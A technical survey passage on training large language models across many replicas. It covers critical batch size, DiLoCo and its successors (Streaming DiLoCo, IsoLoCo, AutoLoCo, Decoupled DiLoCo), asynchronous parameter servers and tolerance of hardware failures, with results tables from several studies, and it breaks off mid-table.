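When Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million parameters on 12 billion tokens, the loss was lowest, at 2.563, with a batch of about half a million tokens. A batch a quarter of that size gave 2.579, which conflicts with the trade-off formula's implication that the smallest batch always makes the best use of data. Bergsma and colleagues weren't sure why this happened, and suggested that very small batches may need different optimiser settings. Large batches raised the loss far more, to 2.637 at 4 million tokens, close to the critical size, and to 2.891 at 16.5 million.

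### How the limit moves during a run

The studies above assign one critical batch size to a whole run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it at successive points during the training of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open language model. They started several copies of the run from a saved checkpoint, each with a different batch size, and trained each copy on another 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical size as the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss from smaller batches.

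The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both model sizes, which again suggests that the number of parameters has little effect.

The levelling off is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. If the limit stops rising partway through a run, training on more text should eventually stop increasing the number of replicas that can help. Merrill and colleagues left open whether their curve is compatible with square-root growth. Their test may also understate the limit late in training. With a batch of 17 million tokens, 2 billion tokens last only about 120 steps, so the loss has little time to recover from the change in batch size. They acknowledged that a longer test might give larger values.

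The gradient noise scale, measured at the same checkpoints, underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, but developers train language models with Adam on loss surfaces that are probably far less regular. The noise scale explains why the useful batch size has a limit, but it is a poor estimate of that limit for these models.

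The critical batch size is low early in training, which suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it later. Merrill and colleagues tried this with the 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch from 1,024 documents to 2,048 and then to 4,096. After a further 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, this run reached a loss of 2.543 with 43% fewer steps than a run that kept the small batch throughout, which reached 2.549. A run that used the large batch from the beginning took 75% fewer steps and ended at 2.551. The differences in loss are tiny and come from single runs, so the experiment is stronger evidence that large batches did little harm to the loss than that the gradual increase was necessary.

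Loss may also not be the best measure of how large a batch a developer can use. On a set of question-answering, mathematics and coding tasks, the small-batch run did slightly better than both of the others. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports a clearer case from models trained on records of user activity. The critical batch size was about 570 examples when measured by loss, but only about a third of that when measured by metrics that score higher when the model ranks the right item near the top.

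### Newer optimisers

These language-model studies used Adam or its variant AdamW. Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, may allow larger batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that models with 500 million parameters generally reached the same loss in fewer steps with Muon than with AdamW, across the batch sizes tested. Needing fewer steps doesn't by itself raise the critical batch size. If Muon needed 30% fewer steps at every batch size, S_min and E_min would both fall by 30% and their ratio would stay the same. The paper also warns against inferring a critical batch size from the point where a curve of such results appears to bend.

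*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) derives a critical batch size for Muon that depends on gradient variance and the optimiser's settings. It also cites large-scale experiments in which Muon remained efficient as batches grew. The theory defines the critical batch size as the one that minimises the total number of gradient calculations, so its values aren't directly comparable with those above.

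*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) studies another recent training method. In models trained on 10.4 billion tokens, increasing the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best loss by at most 0.004. In the AdamW experiments on 12 billion tokens by Bergsma and colleagues, increasing it from 500,000 to 2 million tokens raised the loss by about 0.03. The models and training text differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better optimiser can raise the limit noticeably. None of these studies measured whether the limit also grows faster with data under the newer methods.

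### A ceiling that rises slowly

For a run on 15 trillion tokens, the length of Apertus's, the formula from Bergsma and colleagues puts the 20% threshold at a batch of about 24 million tokens and the doubling point at about 118 million. If each replica processed about 131,000 tokens per step, as Llama 3's copies did, the run would reach the 20% threshold with 180 replicas and the doubling point with 900. These figures extrapolate the fit about a hundredfold beyond most of its data. They are too high if the limit levels off as it did for OLMo, and may be too low if newer optimisers raise it.

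The critical batch size grows much more slowly than the compute of a run. If a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter and increases compute a hundredfold, the model and its data each grow tenfold. The critical batch size becomes only 2.9 times as large, so the run needs about 3.5 times as many steps. To finish in the same time at the same utilisation, the developer needs a hundred times as many chips. If each replica processes as much text per step as before, only 2.9 times as many replicas can do useful work, and each replica, now ten times the size, must spread over about 35 times as many chips. Dividing a model that finely requires more tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism, which becomes less efficient as the pieces shrink.

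Developers can use more replicas if they train a smaller model on more text. When Bergsma and colleagues used large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter gave a better trade-off between loss, compute and time than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Their measure of time assumes that developers speed up training only by enlarging the batch. If developers could also split a larger model across more chips without adding time, the advantage would shift towards larger models.

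The ceiling remains when replicas exchange updates less often. If replicas train alone for 100 steps and then average their weight changes, the averaging still reduces noise, and another replica adds little once little noise remains. The formulas don't apply exactly, because each replica also makes progress between exchanges, and DiLoCo tolerates larger combined batches than a synchronous run. In reinforcement learning, adding actors enlarges the batch of experience in the same way, although the Dota result shows that very large batches can still be useful for a hard, varied task. The ceiling exists because all these instances are estimating the same improvement to one set of weights, so it doesn't apply to agents that keep their own weights and learn different tasks.

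## Replicas that synchronise every few hundred steps

Replicas can avoid most of their network traffic by training separately for H steps and exchanging only the results. Averaging those results doesn't give the same update that a single chip would have computed from the same text, so the model may learn less. This effect is small for a few replicas of a large model, but it grows quickly with the number of replicas.

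### From local SGD to DiLoCo

The simplest method of this kind is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a basic optimiser that moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of each batch. In local SGD, each replica runs SGD alone for a while, and then all the replicas adopt the average of their weights. Stich (2018) proved in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that on convex problems, where the loss has a single valley, local SGD converges as fast per gradient computed as ordinary large-batch training. Over T steps, it can cut the number of exchanges by a factor of up to √T, so a run of 10,000 steps might need only 100. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

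Federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the same loop to train on mobile devices whose data has to stay private. A server sends out the model, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights. Later researchers passed the averaged change to a second optimiser instead of adopting the average directly.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this two-level scheme to language models. One round works as follows:

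1. Every replica copies the shared weights θ.
2. Replica i takes H steps with AdamW on its own share of the text and arrives at weights θᵢ.
3. It computes its total change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The replicas average their changes into a single Δ.
5. The outer step treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

6. Every replica receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

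Here v is a decaying sum of past changes, μ is the fraction of it that survives each round, and η is the outer learning rate. This rule is called Nesterov momentum. Douillard and colleagues used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. Setting μ to 0 and η to 1 would turn the outer step into plain averaging. Each replica keeps its own AdamW averages throughout, because sharing them too would have tripled the traffic without significant improvement.

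### Why momentum beats plain averaging

Momentum amplifies changes that keep the same direction from round to round. If the replicas produce the same average change Δ in every round, the sum v grows towards Δ/(1 − μ), or 10Δ, and each outer step then moves the shared weights by 0.7 × 10Δ = 7Δ. If the change reverses direction every round, each outer step moves them by only about 1Δ.

Amplifying the outer step is useful because averaging shortens the replicas' changes. Without amplification, the shared model would move much less than any replica had. Each replica's change has a part that would help on any text and a part that reflects the particular text it read. Averaging k replicas' changes preserves the common part but divides the squared length of the text-specific parts by k if they are unrelated. When Douillard and colleagues gave the replicas different kinds of text, the length of the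 averaged change was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replicas, as expected if the changes were unrelated.

In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 178 million parameters. Adding momentum to the outer step lowered the loss from 2.990 to 2.950 with eight replicas and from 3.601 to 3.355 with 128 replicas.

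Momentum can't undo all the harm from drift. The loss is not a linear function of the weights, so averaging several good sets of weights can produce a worse one. Replicas that start each round from the same point usually stay in the same region of low loss, which is why averaging can work. But a change that helps on one replica's text can still conflict with a change that helps on another's.

Douillard and colleagues compared intervals of 250, 500 and 1,000 steps and found that the replicas' changes were more alike at longer intervals. They suggested that over many steps the random noise averages out and leaves a common direction. The model still got slightly worse with less frequent exchange. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 2.9% higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50.

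### The first results

In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model in the usual way for 24,000 steps, then for another 64,000 steps with eight DiLoCo replicas. They compared the result with other ways to continue from the same point. Times in the table exclude communication time, and lower perplexity is better.

| Continuation | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
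|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Synchronous run with eight times the batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight DiLoCo replicas, H = 500 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than a synchronous run that used the same compute and communicated 500 times as often. The comparison probably overstates DiLoCo's advantage, however, because the paper lists a single inner learning rate, and a batch eight times as large often works best with a higher one. The last row gives a stricter test of learning per unit of compute. Using the same compute for eight times as many small steps, one after another, produced a better model than either parallel method. Douillard and colleagues acknowledged that DiLoCo gains speed but uses compute and data less efficiently.

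Going from 8 replicas to 64 multiplied the compute by eight but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, as the limit on useful batch size would suggest. DiLoCo tolerated unreliable communication better, with perplexity rising by only 2.1% when each replica had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange.

### The slow link again

In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, each exchange took about 33 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and each step needed 33 seconds of computation. With H = 500, the replicas make that transfer once every 500 steps, which comes to

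1,960 seconds / 500 ≈ 4 seconds per local step

The run now takes about 12% longer than it would with instant communication, so the chips compute for 89% of the time. With shorter intervals, the transfer would add much more time per step, about 20 seconds with H = 100 and about 65 seconds with H = 30.

The replicas still send everything in one burst. They compute for about four and a half hours and then all wait for 33 minutes.

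### Fragments, overlap and four-bit numbers

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of that wait with three changes.

They divided the model into fragments of three layers and exchanged each fragment on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas would exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each weight is still exchanged every 100 steps, but the peak load on the network is lower. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, which cuts the peak load by a factor of eight. The replicas keep training all their layers between exchanges. Freezing the layers that were not due for exchange, as a rival method did, raised the loss of a 500-million-parameter model from 2.67 to 3.21.

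Replicas also keep training while a fragment is being sent. When the averaged change arrives a few steps later, each replica applies the outer step to the old shared version of the fragment, then blends the result with its own current weights, for instance by taking the midpoint. The loss rose by less than 0.2% for delays of up to ten steps, and the researchers recommended a maximum of five.

Finally, they sent each number in four bits, one for the sign and three for a power of two. The receiving replicas added the numbers at full 32-bit precision. The researchers found no loss of quality from the rounding.

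They tested the combination on a model with a billion parameters and H = 100. After 25 billion tokens, the synchronous run had a loss of 2.67 and Streaming DiLoCo 2.66. After 250 billion tokens, both had a loss of 2.45. In the shorter run, the synchronous method exchanged 441 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo 1.1. Of this 400-fold reduction, a factor of 100 came from exchanging data less often and a factor of four from using fewer bits per number. They estimated that a connection of 1 gigabit per second would lengthen the synchronous run from 0.67 hours to 109, but Streaming DiLoCo to only 0.88.

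Larger models don't necessarily need a faster connection, because their steps last longer and leave more time for each transfer. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The synchronous runs needed about 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second, respectively.

The method also saves memory. Ordinary DiLoCo stores five numbers per weight instead of three, because each replica also keeps the last shared weights and the outer momentum. With fragments, the chips need these two extra numbers only for the fragment in transit, and the rest can stay in the host computer's slower memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this adds about 20 gigabytes to the 1,117 that the other three numbers take up.

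The quality results come mainly from two replicas, the easiest case. The overlap may also depend on exchanging the model in fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reimplemented only the overlap, with a delay of five steps, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without fragments. The loss jumped at each merge, and the run diverged after about 900 steps with H = 100. With the interval and outer learning rate that the Streaming DiLoCo paper recommends, it diverged after about 500 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* concludes that exchanging the model in fragments is crucial for coping with late updates.

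### Sending only some of the changes

Replicas can also leave out most of each update by using top-k sparsification, which sends only the largest changes. With error feedback, each replica stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to its next update, so a weight that moves slightly in the same direction every round eventually accumulates a change large enough to send.

SparseLoCo combines sparsification and low-precision numbers with DiLoCo's long intervals between synchronisations, and Covenant AI uses it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Epoch AI calculates that sending a quarter of the values at four bits each would let the same connection support a model eight times as large as an ordinary 8-bit exchange does. In the 70-billion-parameter example, it would cut the 33-minute transfer to about two minutes. The actual savings would be smaller because the replicas must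 also identify which weights the values belong to.

Evidence on how leaving out values affects model quality is mixed. In the original DiLoCo experiments, leaving out half of the values raised perplexity by 0.4%, and leaving out three quarters raised it by 1.7%. The Streaming DiLoCo paper found that setting values to zero did significantly more harm than lowering their precision, especially when the values were chosen at random. Neither paper describes using error feedback, as SparseLoCo does, so their results may understate how well SparseLoCo works.

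### Loss by model size and number of replicas

Charles and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with synchronous training. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 replicas and H = 30. The replicas divided a common batch between them, so every method used the same text and compute. For each combination, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes, widening the search until the best value no longer lay at its edge. They then used the trends in the best values to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which would have taken too much compute to tune.

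The table gives the losses. The last column converts them to compute as before, assuming that model size and the amount of training text grow together.

| Parameters | Synchronous run | 1 replica with outer step | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute penalty for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 2.1 |
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 | 1.8 |
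| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 1.6 |
| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 | 1.5 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.3 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.2 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not trained | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not trained | – |

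The gap between DiLoCo and the synchronous run shrinks as the model grows to 2.4 billion parameters. From that size on, DiLoCo with two replicas performs better than the synchronous run.

The single-replica results suggest that DiLoCo can outperform ordinary training because of the outer step, not because the replicas train separately. A single replica with an outer step is still a synchronous run, since all the chips exchange gradients at every step. The only difference from ordinary training is that every 30 steps, the run treats the total change in its weights over those steps as a gradient and applies momentum to it. This needs no extra communication between separate groups of chips, and it lowered the loss at every model size. Two replicas never clearly beat one, and at 4 and 10 billion parameters the best losses of the two setups differ by no more than 0.003.

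The single replica is a fairer baseline because a developer with a fast network could use the outer step too. Compared with it, eight replicas of the 2.4-billion-parameter model have a penalty of about 1.33 instead of 1.23. The higher penalty is still below the break-even value of 1.5 from the simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, but well above the 1.11 for the smaller cluster.

The single replica's advantage depends on its settings. With a different method of predicting them, its loss at 10 billion parameters was 2.103, worse than the synchronous run's 2.090.

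Charles and colleagues also varied the synchronisation interval, H, from 1 to 300 steps. Loss rose as H increased from 5 to 300, but less steeply for larger models. Results were worst at H = 1, where the outer momentum acts on top of AdamW at every step. The best outer learning rate increased with both the number of replicas and H but hardly changed with model size, so developers can tune it on small models.

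### Larger batches

DiLoCo works best with larger batches than synchronous training does. For a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the best total batch for eight replicas is about 3.5 times the best batch for a synchronous run. At these batch sizes, the eight-replica run needs fewer than a third as many steps to train on the same amount of text, and each replica processes less than half as much text per step as the synchronous run.

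The synchronous run got worse quickly beyond its best batch size, and at large enough batches even eight replicas beat it. The compute penalty therefore depends on how fast the developer wants to finish. A developer who can wait would choose the synchronous run with a small batch, but one who needs to spread the work over many chips at once might lose less with DiLoCo.

Here too, part of the benefit comes from the outer step. Doubling or quadrupling the batch size had little effect on the single replica with an outer step, but made the ordinary synchronous run much worse. The largest useful batch size therefore depends somewhat on the method, though these experiments show it changing only by a small factor and don't suggest that the limit disappears.

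### What more replicas cost in compute

Epoch AI's naive extrapolation of the penalty from 8 replicas to 10,000 matches the power law M^0.195, where M is the number of replicas. This formula gives a penalty of 1.5 with 8 replicas and 6 with 10,000.

A penalty of 1.5 fits the 335-million-parameter model but is too high for larger ones. Charles and colleagues fitted several formulas and tested them on held-out results from the 2.4-billion-parameter model. A formula that let the number of replicas change the effect of model size had little more than half the error of one that treated the two as independent. The independent formula implies a penalty of about 1.6 for eight replicas at every model size.

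The penalty may not keep falling to zero. The separate curves for the synchronous run and for four replicas cross at about 4 billion parameters, and they predict that four replicas will be about 0.35% ahead at 10 billion. In the actual runs, four replicas were about 0.3% behind at both sizes, much as they had been at 2.4 billion. The settings for these runs were predictions, so better tuning might have closed the gap. As they stand, the results suggest that the penalty for four replicas levels off between 5% and 10%.

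The extrapolation to thousands of replicas holds up less well. Horoi and colleagues trained models with up to 128 replicas, again with H = 30, the same total compute and a fixed total batch size.

| Replicas | Loss, 178 million parameters | Loss, 512 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous run | 2.881 | 2.633 |
| 1 | 2.869 | 2.630 |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.675 |
| 16 | 3.005 | 2.706 |
| 32 | 3.077 | 2.767 |
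| 64 | 3.195 | 2.863 |
| 128 | 3.355 | not trained |

The fall in loss between the two model sizes gives a rough way to convert loss into compute. With eight replicas, the compute penalty is about 1.7 for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger, close to the values from Charles and colleagues at similar sizes. With 64 replicas, it is about 7 and 5, respectively. Epoch AI's rule gives 2.25 for 64 replicas and would reach 5 only at about 4,000 replicas. For small models, the penalty therefore rises much faster with the number of replicas than in the naive extrapolation.

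The fixed total batch makes this test severe. With 128 replicas, each one read only about 4,000 tokens per step, or two sequences, so its steps were very noisy. A longer run on a larger model could use a larger total batch and give each replica more text. But in a 15-trillion-token run, a batch of 118 million tokens would double the data requirement and still give each of 10,000 replicas fewer than 12,000 tokens per step. Most of those replicas would add little, even if DiLoCo can use a batch a few times larger.

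### Borrowing from model merging

Part of the penalty may come from averaging the changes too crudely. Horoi and colleagues noticed that a DiLoCo round resembles merging copies of a model fine-tuned on different tasks. Researchers have invented many ways to reduce conflicts between such copies, and Horoi and colleagues tried five of them in place of the plain average, using eight replicas of the 178-million-parameter model and no outer momentum.

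| Way of combining the changes | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.990 |
| TIES (drops small changes and those with a minority sign) | 2.997 |
| DARE (drops changes at random and enlarges the rest) | 2.993 |
| TSV-M (makes the replicas' main directions less alike) | 3.160 |
| Iso-C (gives every direction equal strength) | 2.929 |
| Iso-CTS (Iso-C plus directions specific to each replica) | 2.986 |

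Only Iso-C helped much. It treats the combined change to each weight matrix as a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength, and sets all the strengths to their mean. Most of the benefit came from weakening the strongest directions. The other methods are designed to preserve each copy's special skills, but DiLoCo's replicas all learn the same task and so have few such skills.

IsoLoCo adds momentum to Iso-C. With 64 replicas of the 512-million-parameter model, it lowered the loss from DiLoCo's 2.863 to 2.716 and reduced the compute penalty from about 5 to about 1.7. With 16 replicas or fewer, it beat the synchronous run. But that run used AdamW, and a synchronous run with Muon might have beaten IsoLoCo, because Muon evens out the directions of its updates in a way similar to IsoLoCo.

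IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo also shrinks when the replicas train for longer between synchronisations. With eight replicas of the smaller model, it fell from 0.061 at H = 30 to 0.017 at H = 240. IsoLoCo may therefore help least over slow connections, which require long intervals and give developers the strongest reason to use DiLoCo.

### Adapting the interval

*AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the interval between synchronisations during training. As the learning rate falls, each step moves the weights less, so the replicas can train alone for longer before they drift too far apart.

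After every round, the software measures how far the replicas have moved and how much of that movement remains after averaging. If both quantities look normal for the amount of training in the round, it tries a longer interval. If the replicas have drifted unusually far, it shortens the next one. It also adjusts the outer step for the amount of training in the round. When a round contains 1.5 times the usual training, measured by the sum of the learning rates, it changes a momentum of 0.9 to 0.9^1.5, or about 0.85, and raises the outer learning rate to compensate.

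He and colleagues trained a model with 215 million parameters for 50,000 steps on eight replicas. The synchronous run reached a validation loss of 2.7233. DiLoCo reached 2.8020 with 100 exchanges, and AutoLoCo, which used adaptive intervals to reduce the number of exchanges to 73, reached 2.7842. The adaptive intervals alone don't explain the improvement over DiLoCo. In a test with four replicas, changing only the intervals raised the training loss slightly, from DiLoCo's 2.825 to 2.831, and adding the momentum adjustment raised it to 2.848. Only the full combination, with the corrected outer step, improved on DiLoCo, reaching 2.812.

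### Why the results differ

Published comparisons between DiLoCo and synchronous training range from a small gain to a clear loss.

| Experiment | Parameters | Replicas | H | DiLoCo's loss relative to synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues | 150 million | 8 | 500 | −0.7% |
| Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | −0.4% to 0% |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | +1.1% |
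| Horoi and colleagues | 512 million | 8 | 30 | +1.6% |
| He and colleagues | 215 million | 8 | 500 | +2.9% |

Model size explains much of the difference between the last three rows. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, eight replicas were 2.3% behind at 180 million parameters and 2.0% behind at 335 million. A 215-million-parameter model should therefore be a little over 2% behind even with frequent exchanges.

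The much longer interval could easily account for the rest of AutoLoCo's 2.9%. When Horoi and colleagues raised H from 30 to 240, DiLoCo's loss rose by 2%. But their runs lasted only about 6,800 steps, so an interval of 240 allowed only 28 outer steps. The DiLoCo run by He and colleagues had 100, and the original experiment had 128. The same H may do less harm in a longer run, where the outer momentum has more rounds to build up.

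The comparison depends on how well each method was tuned. Charles and colleagues tuned the synchronous run and DiLoCo separately, so their results are the most reliable guide to the penalty at moderate sizes. The original experiment probably put the synchronous run at a disadvantage. The study by He and colleagues may have put DiLoCo at a disadvantage, because they took its settings from earlier work and added a correction to the outer step only for their own method.

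Their fine-tuning experiment shows how much that can matter, even for a large model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on conversations, using eight replicas and a total batch of only 32 examples. DiLoCo's test loss was 4% higher than the synchronous run's (0.911 compared with 0.875), and it solved 15% of a set of programming problems instead of 26%. AutoLoCo came within 0.3% of the synchronous loss and solved 23% of the problems, although it exchanged less often than DiLoCo (49 times instead of 65). Infrequent exchange alone therefore can't explain DiLoCo's poor result, and its outer settings are the likelier cause.

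## Replicas that never wait for one another

DiLoCo's replicas exchange their changes rarely, but every replica has to take part in each exchange, so a slow or broken one still holds up the rest. In asynchronous training, each replica sends its results when they are ready and keeps training without waiting for the others. Google researchers trained neural networks this way in 2012. Four years later, other Google researchers argued against it because replicas that don't wait work from outdated weights.

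### The parameter server and stale gradients

Jeff Dean and colleagues described the classic design in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012). A group of machines called the parameter server holds the weights. Each worker has its own copy of the model. It fetches the current weights, computes a gradient on its share of the data and sends the gradient back. The server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives, so if one worker fails, the others can continue.

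By the time a worker's gradient arrives, however, other workers have changed the weights. If k workers are equally fast, each of the others delivers about one gradient between the time a worker fetches the weights and the time it delivers its own gradient. The number of updates made in that interval, here about k − 1, is called the gradient's staleness.

Asynchronous updates can overshoot, even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight is currently 1, its best value is 0, and the learning rate is set so that one gradient computed at 1 moves it to 0. If ten workers all fetch the value 1 and compute the same gradient, the first update moves the weight to 0 and the other nine move it to −9.

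A lower learning rate prevents this. For a loss of ½aθ², where θ is the weight and a the curvature, training with gradients that are s updates old converges only if the learning rate η satisfies

ηa < 2 sin(π / (4s + 2))

In this example, the limit on the learning rate is 2 with fresh gradients, about 12 times lower with ten workers, and about 127 times lower with a hundred. The server applies many more updates but has to make each one much smaller, so adding workers gains very little. Real gradients are noisy, and developers usually stay well below the limit, so a little staleness may do no harm. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* recounts that later researchers adjusted the learning rate to the staleness of the gradients.

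### Spare workers

Jianmin Chen and colleagues proposed a simpler answer in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2016). Their method keeps synchronous steps but starts a few more workers than it needs, then averages the first N gradients to arrive and discards the rest. With 104 workers and N = 100, it throws away about 4% of the work, and any four machines can slow down or fail without delaying a step. Every gradient it uses is computed from the current weights. In their experiments, this method trained faster than asynchronous training and reached better test accuracy.

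Spare workers are harder to use with large language models, where one copy of the model can occupy hundreds of chips and a single fault disables the whole copy. Google's elastic runs address a related problem by continuing with the remaining copies until the broken one returns. But the whole run has to pause while the software reorganises it, which takes tens of seconds in the Decoupled DiLoCo simulations. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds, so the run would barely recover from one pause before the next.

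### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, divides the cluster into M learners. Each learner is an ordinary synchronous run on its own chips and its own share of the training text, and may contain many copies of the model. A central synchroniser holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. Its arithmetic is simple enough to run on CPUs, which the team considers much less likely to fail than the TPUs used for training.

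In the team's experiments, the model consists of 24 fragments, and one of them is due for exchange at each step:

1. Every learner trains with its own optimiser. After each step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has read since it last received each fragment.
2. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported. The team usually set K to 1.
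3. It then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more learners can join.
4. It fetches the fragment from the learners that reported and works out how far each has moved from the last shared version. It combines these changes in a weighted average.
5. It applies DiLoCo's outer step to the shared fragment and sends the result to all connected learners.
6. Each learner replaces its own version of the fragment when the new one arrives, normally two steps after the exchange began.

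The learners keep training throughout. After each step, a learner copies its weights into the memory of its host computers, and the synchroniser reads the fragment from there.

The grace window uses time that the exchange would otherwise leave unused. An exchange may take two training steps, so the time to spare is

slack = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise the fragment)

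If a step takes 2 seconds, the quorum reports after 0.5 seconds, and synchronising takes 1 second, then the slack is 2.5 seconds. The synchroniser can use most of it to wait for late learners without delaying any learner.

The average gives each learner a weight of

tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose a healthy learner has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens since the last exchange of a fragment. A learner on slower chips has taken only 12 such steps, so it gets half the weight. A third learner has lost half its chips and taken 24 steps of 500,000 tokens. It has processed as many tokens as the slower learner but gets only a quarter of the healthy learner's weight, because its smaller batches gave noisier steps.

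As in ordinary DiLoCo, plain averaging of the learners' changes produces a shorter change, about 35% of their length with eight learners and 25% with 16. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, then scales the average direction to the average length. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on vision benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6. The gain was smaller with eight learners. Iso-C, the merging method that helped most in the experiments by Horoi and colleagues, did worse than plain averaging here. The team suggests that such methods suit copies that have trained apart for a long time, whereas its learners merge part of the model at almost every step.

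Decoupled DiLoCo avoids the parameter server's main weakness, because each learner computes its gradients on its own current weights. But a learner that misses an exchange still receives the new fragment and overwrites its own, so it loses whatever it had learned in that fragment since the previous exchange. Even a learner that joins on time loses the changes it makes to a fragment during the exchange, about two steps in every 24. Like Chen and colleagues' spare workers, the quorum can waste late work, but a learner can lose one fragment's progress over many steps instead of a single gradient.

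### When a learner drops out

A learner that is briefly interrupted resumes with slightly outdated weights, which the regular exchanges update one fragment at a time. If the interruption is longer, the learner needs a recent copy of the whole model and of the optimiser's averages.

The returning learner connects to the synchroniser and waits for the next fragment, which is stamped with the current step. It then requests a copy of a healthy learner's state. The healthy learner sends the copy only after receiving a fragment with the same stamp, and keeps training in the meantime. While the copy is in transit, the returning learner stores every new fragment that arrives. Once it has the copy, it applies the stored fragments in order and starts training. The team limits this process to 24 steps, so that no returning learner is more out of date than an ordinary learner could be.

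An elastic synchronous run has to stop while a new replica receives the current weights, because that replica must start with the same weights as the others. The pause is short inside a data centre but can be long between distant sites.

Letting learners work at their own pace also makes training harder to repeat. Network delays and failures determine which learners contribute to an exchange, so two runs with the same settings produce different models. This makes faults difficult to track down. The team therefore logs the order of messages, the token counts and the failures, so it can replay a run and get weights that are identical down to the last bit.

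### Quality under simulated failures

The team used this replay system to test failures at scales it could not reproduce physically. It ran about a thousand real chips and wrote artificial logs for clusters of up to 2.4 million chips. Whenever a simulated failure removed a whole group of chips, the team reduced the real batch in proportion.

The main test trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The averages cover seven text and seven vision benchmarks.

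| Arrangement | Simulated chips | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic single run | No failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic single run | 150,000 | 88% | 70.1 | 58.5 |
| Elastic single run | 1.2 million | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Eight learners | No failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Eight learners | 150,000 | 98% | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Eight learners | 1.2 million | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

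Failures had no clear effect on quality in either arrangement, and there is no clear difference in quality between the two. But benchmark averages are an imprecise way to detect a difference. The three single runs used the same method, yet scored 32.4, 33.9 and 36.2 on one vision benchmark. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* doesn't compare the two arrangements' losses.

The text benchmarks rule out a large penalty, but they can't distinguish a moderate one from none. In the team's results, a 2-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way scored 61.8 after 260 billion tokens and 64.5 after 1.3 trillion, so five times the data added 2.7 points. At that rate, 23% more data would add only about 0.35 points. The compute penalty of 1.23 that follows from the 2.4-billion-parameter experiments by Charles and colleagues would thus produce a gap much like the one between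 70.1 and 69.8.

Shorter runs suggest some penalty, at least for images. The team compared eight learners with a single run at three model sizes, each trained on 13 to 16 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Text, single run | Text, eight learners | Vision, single run | Vision, eight learners |
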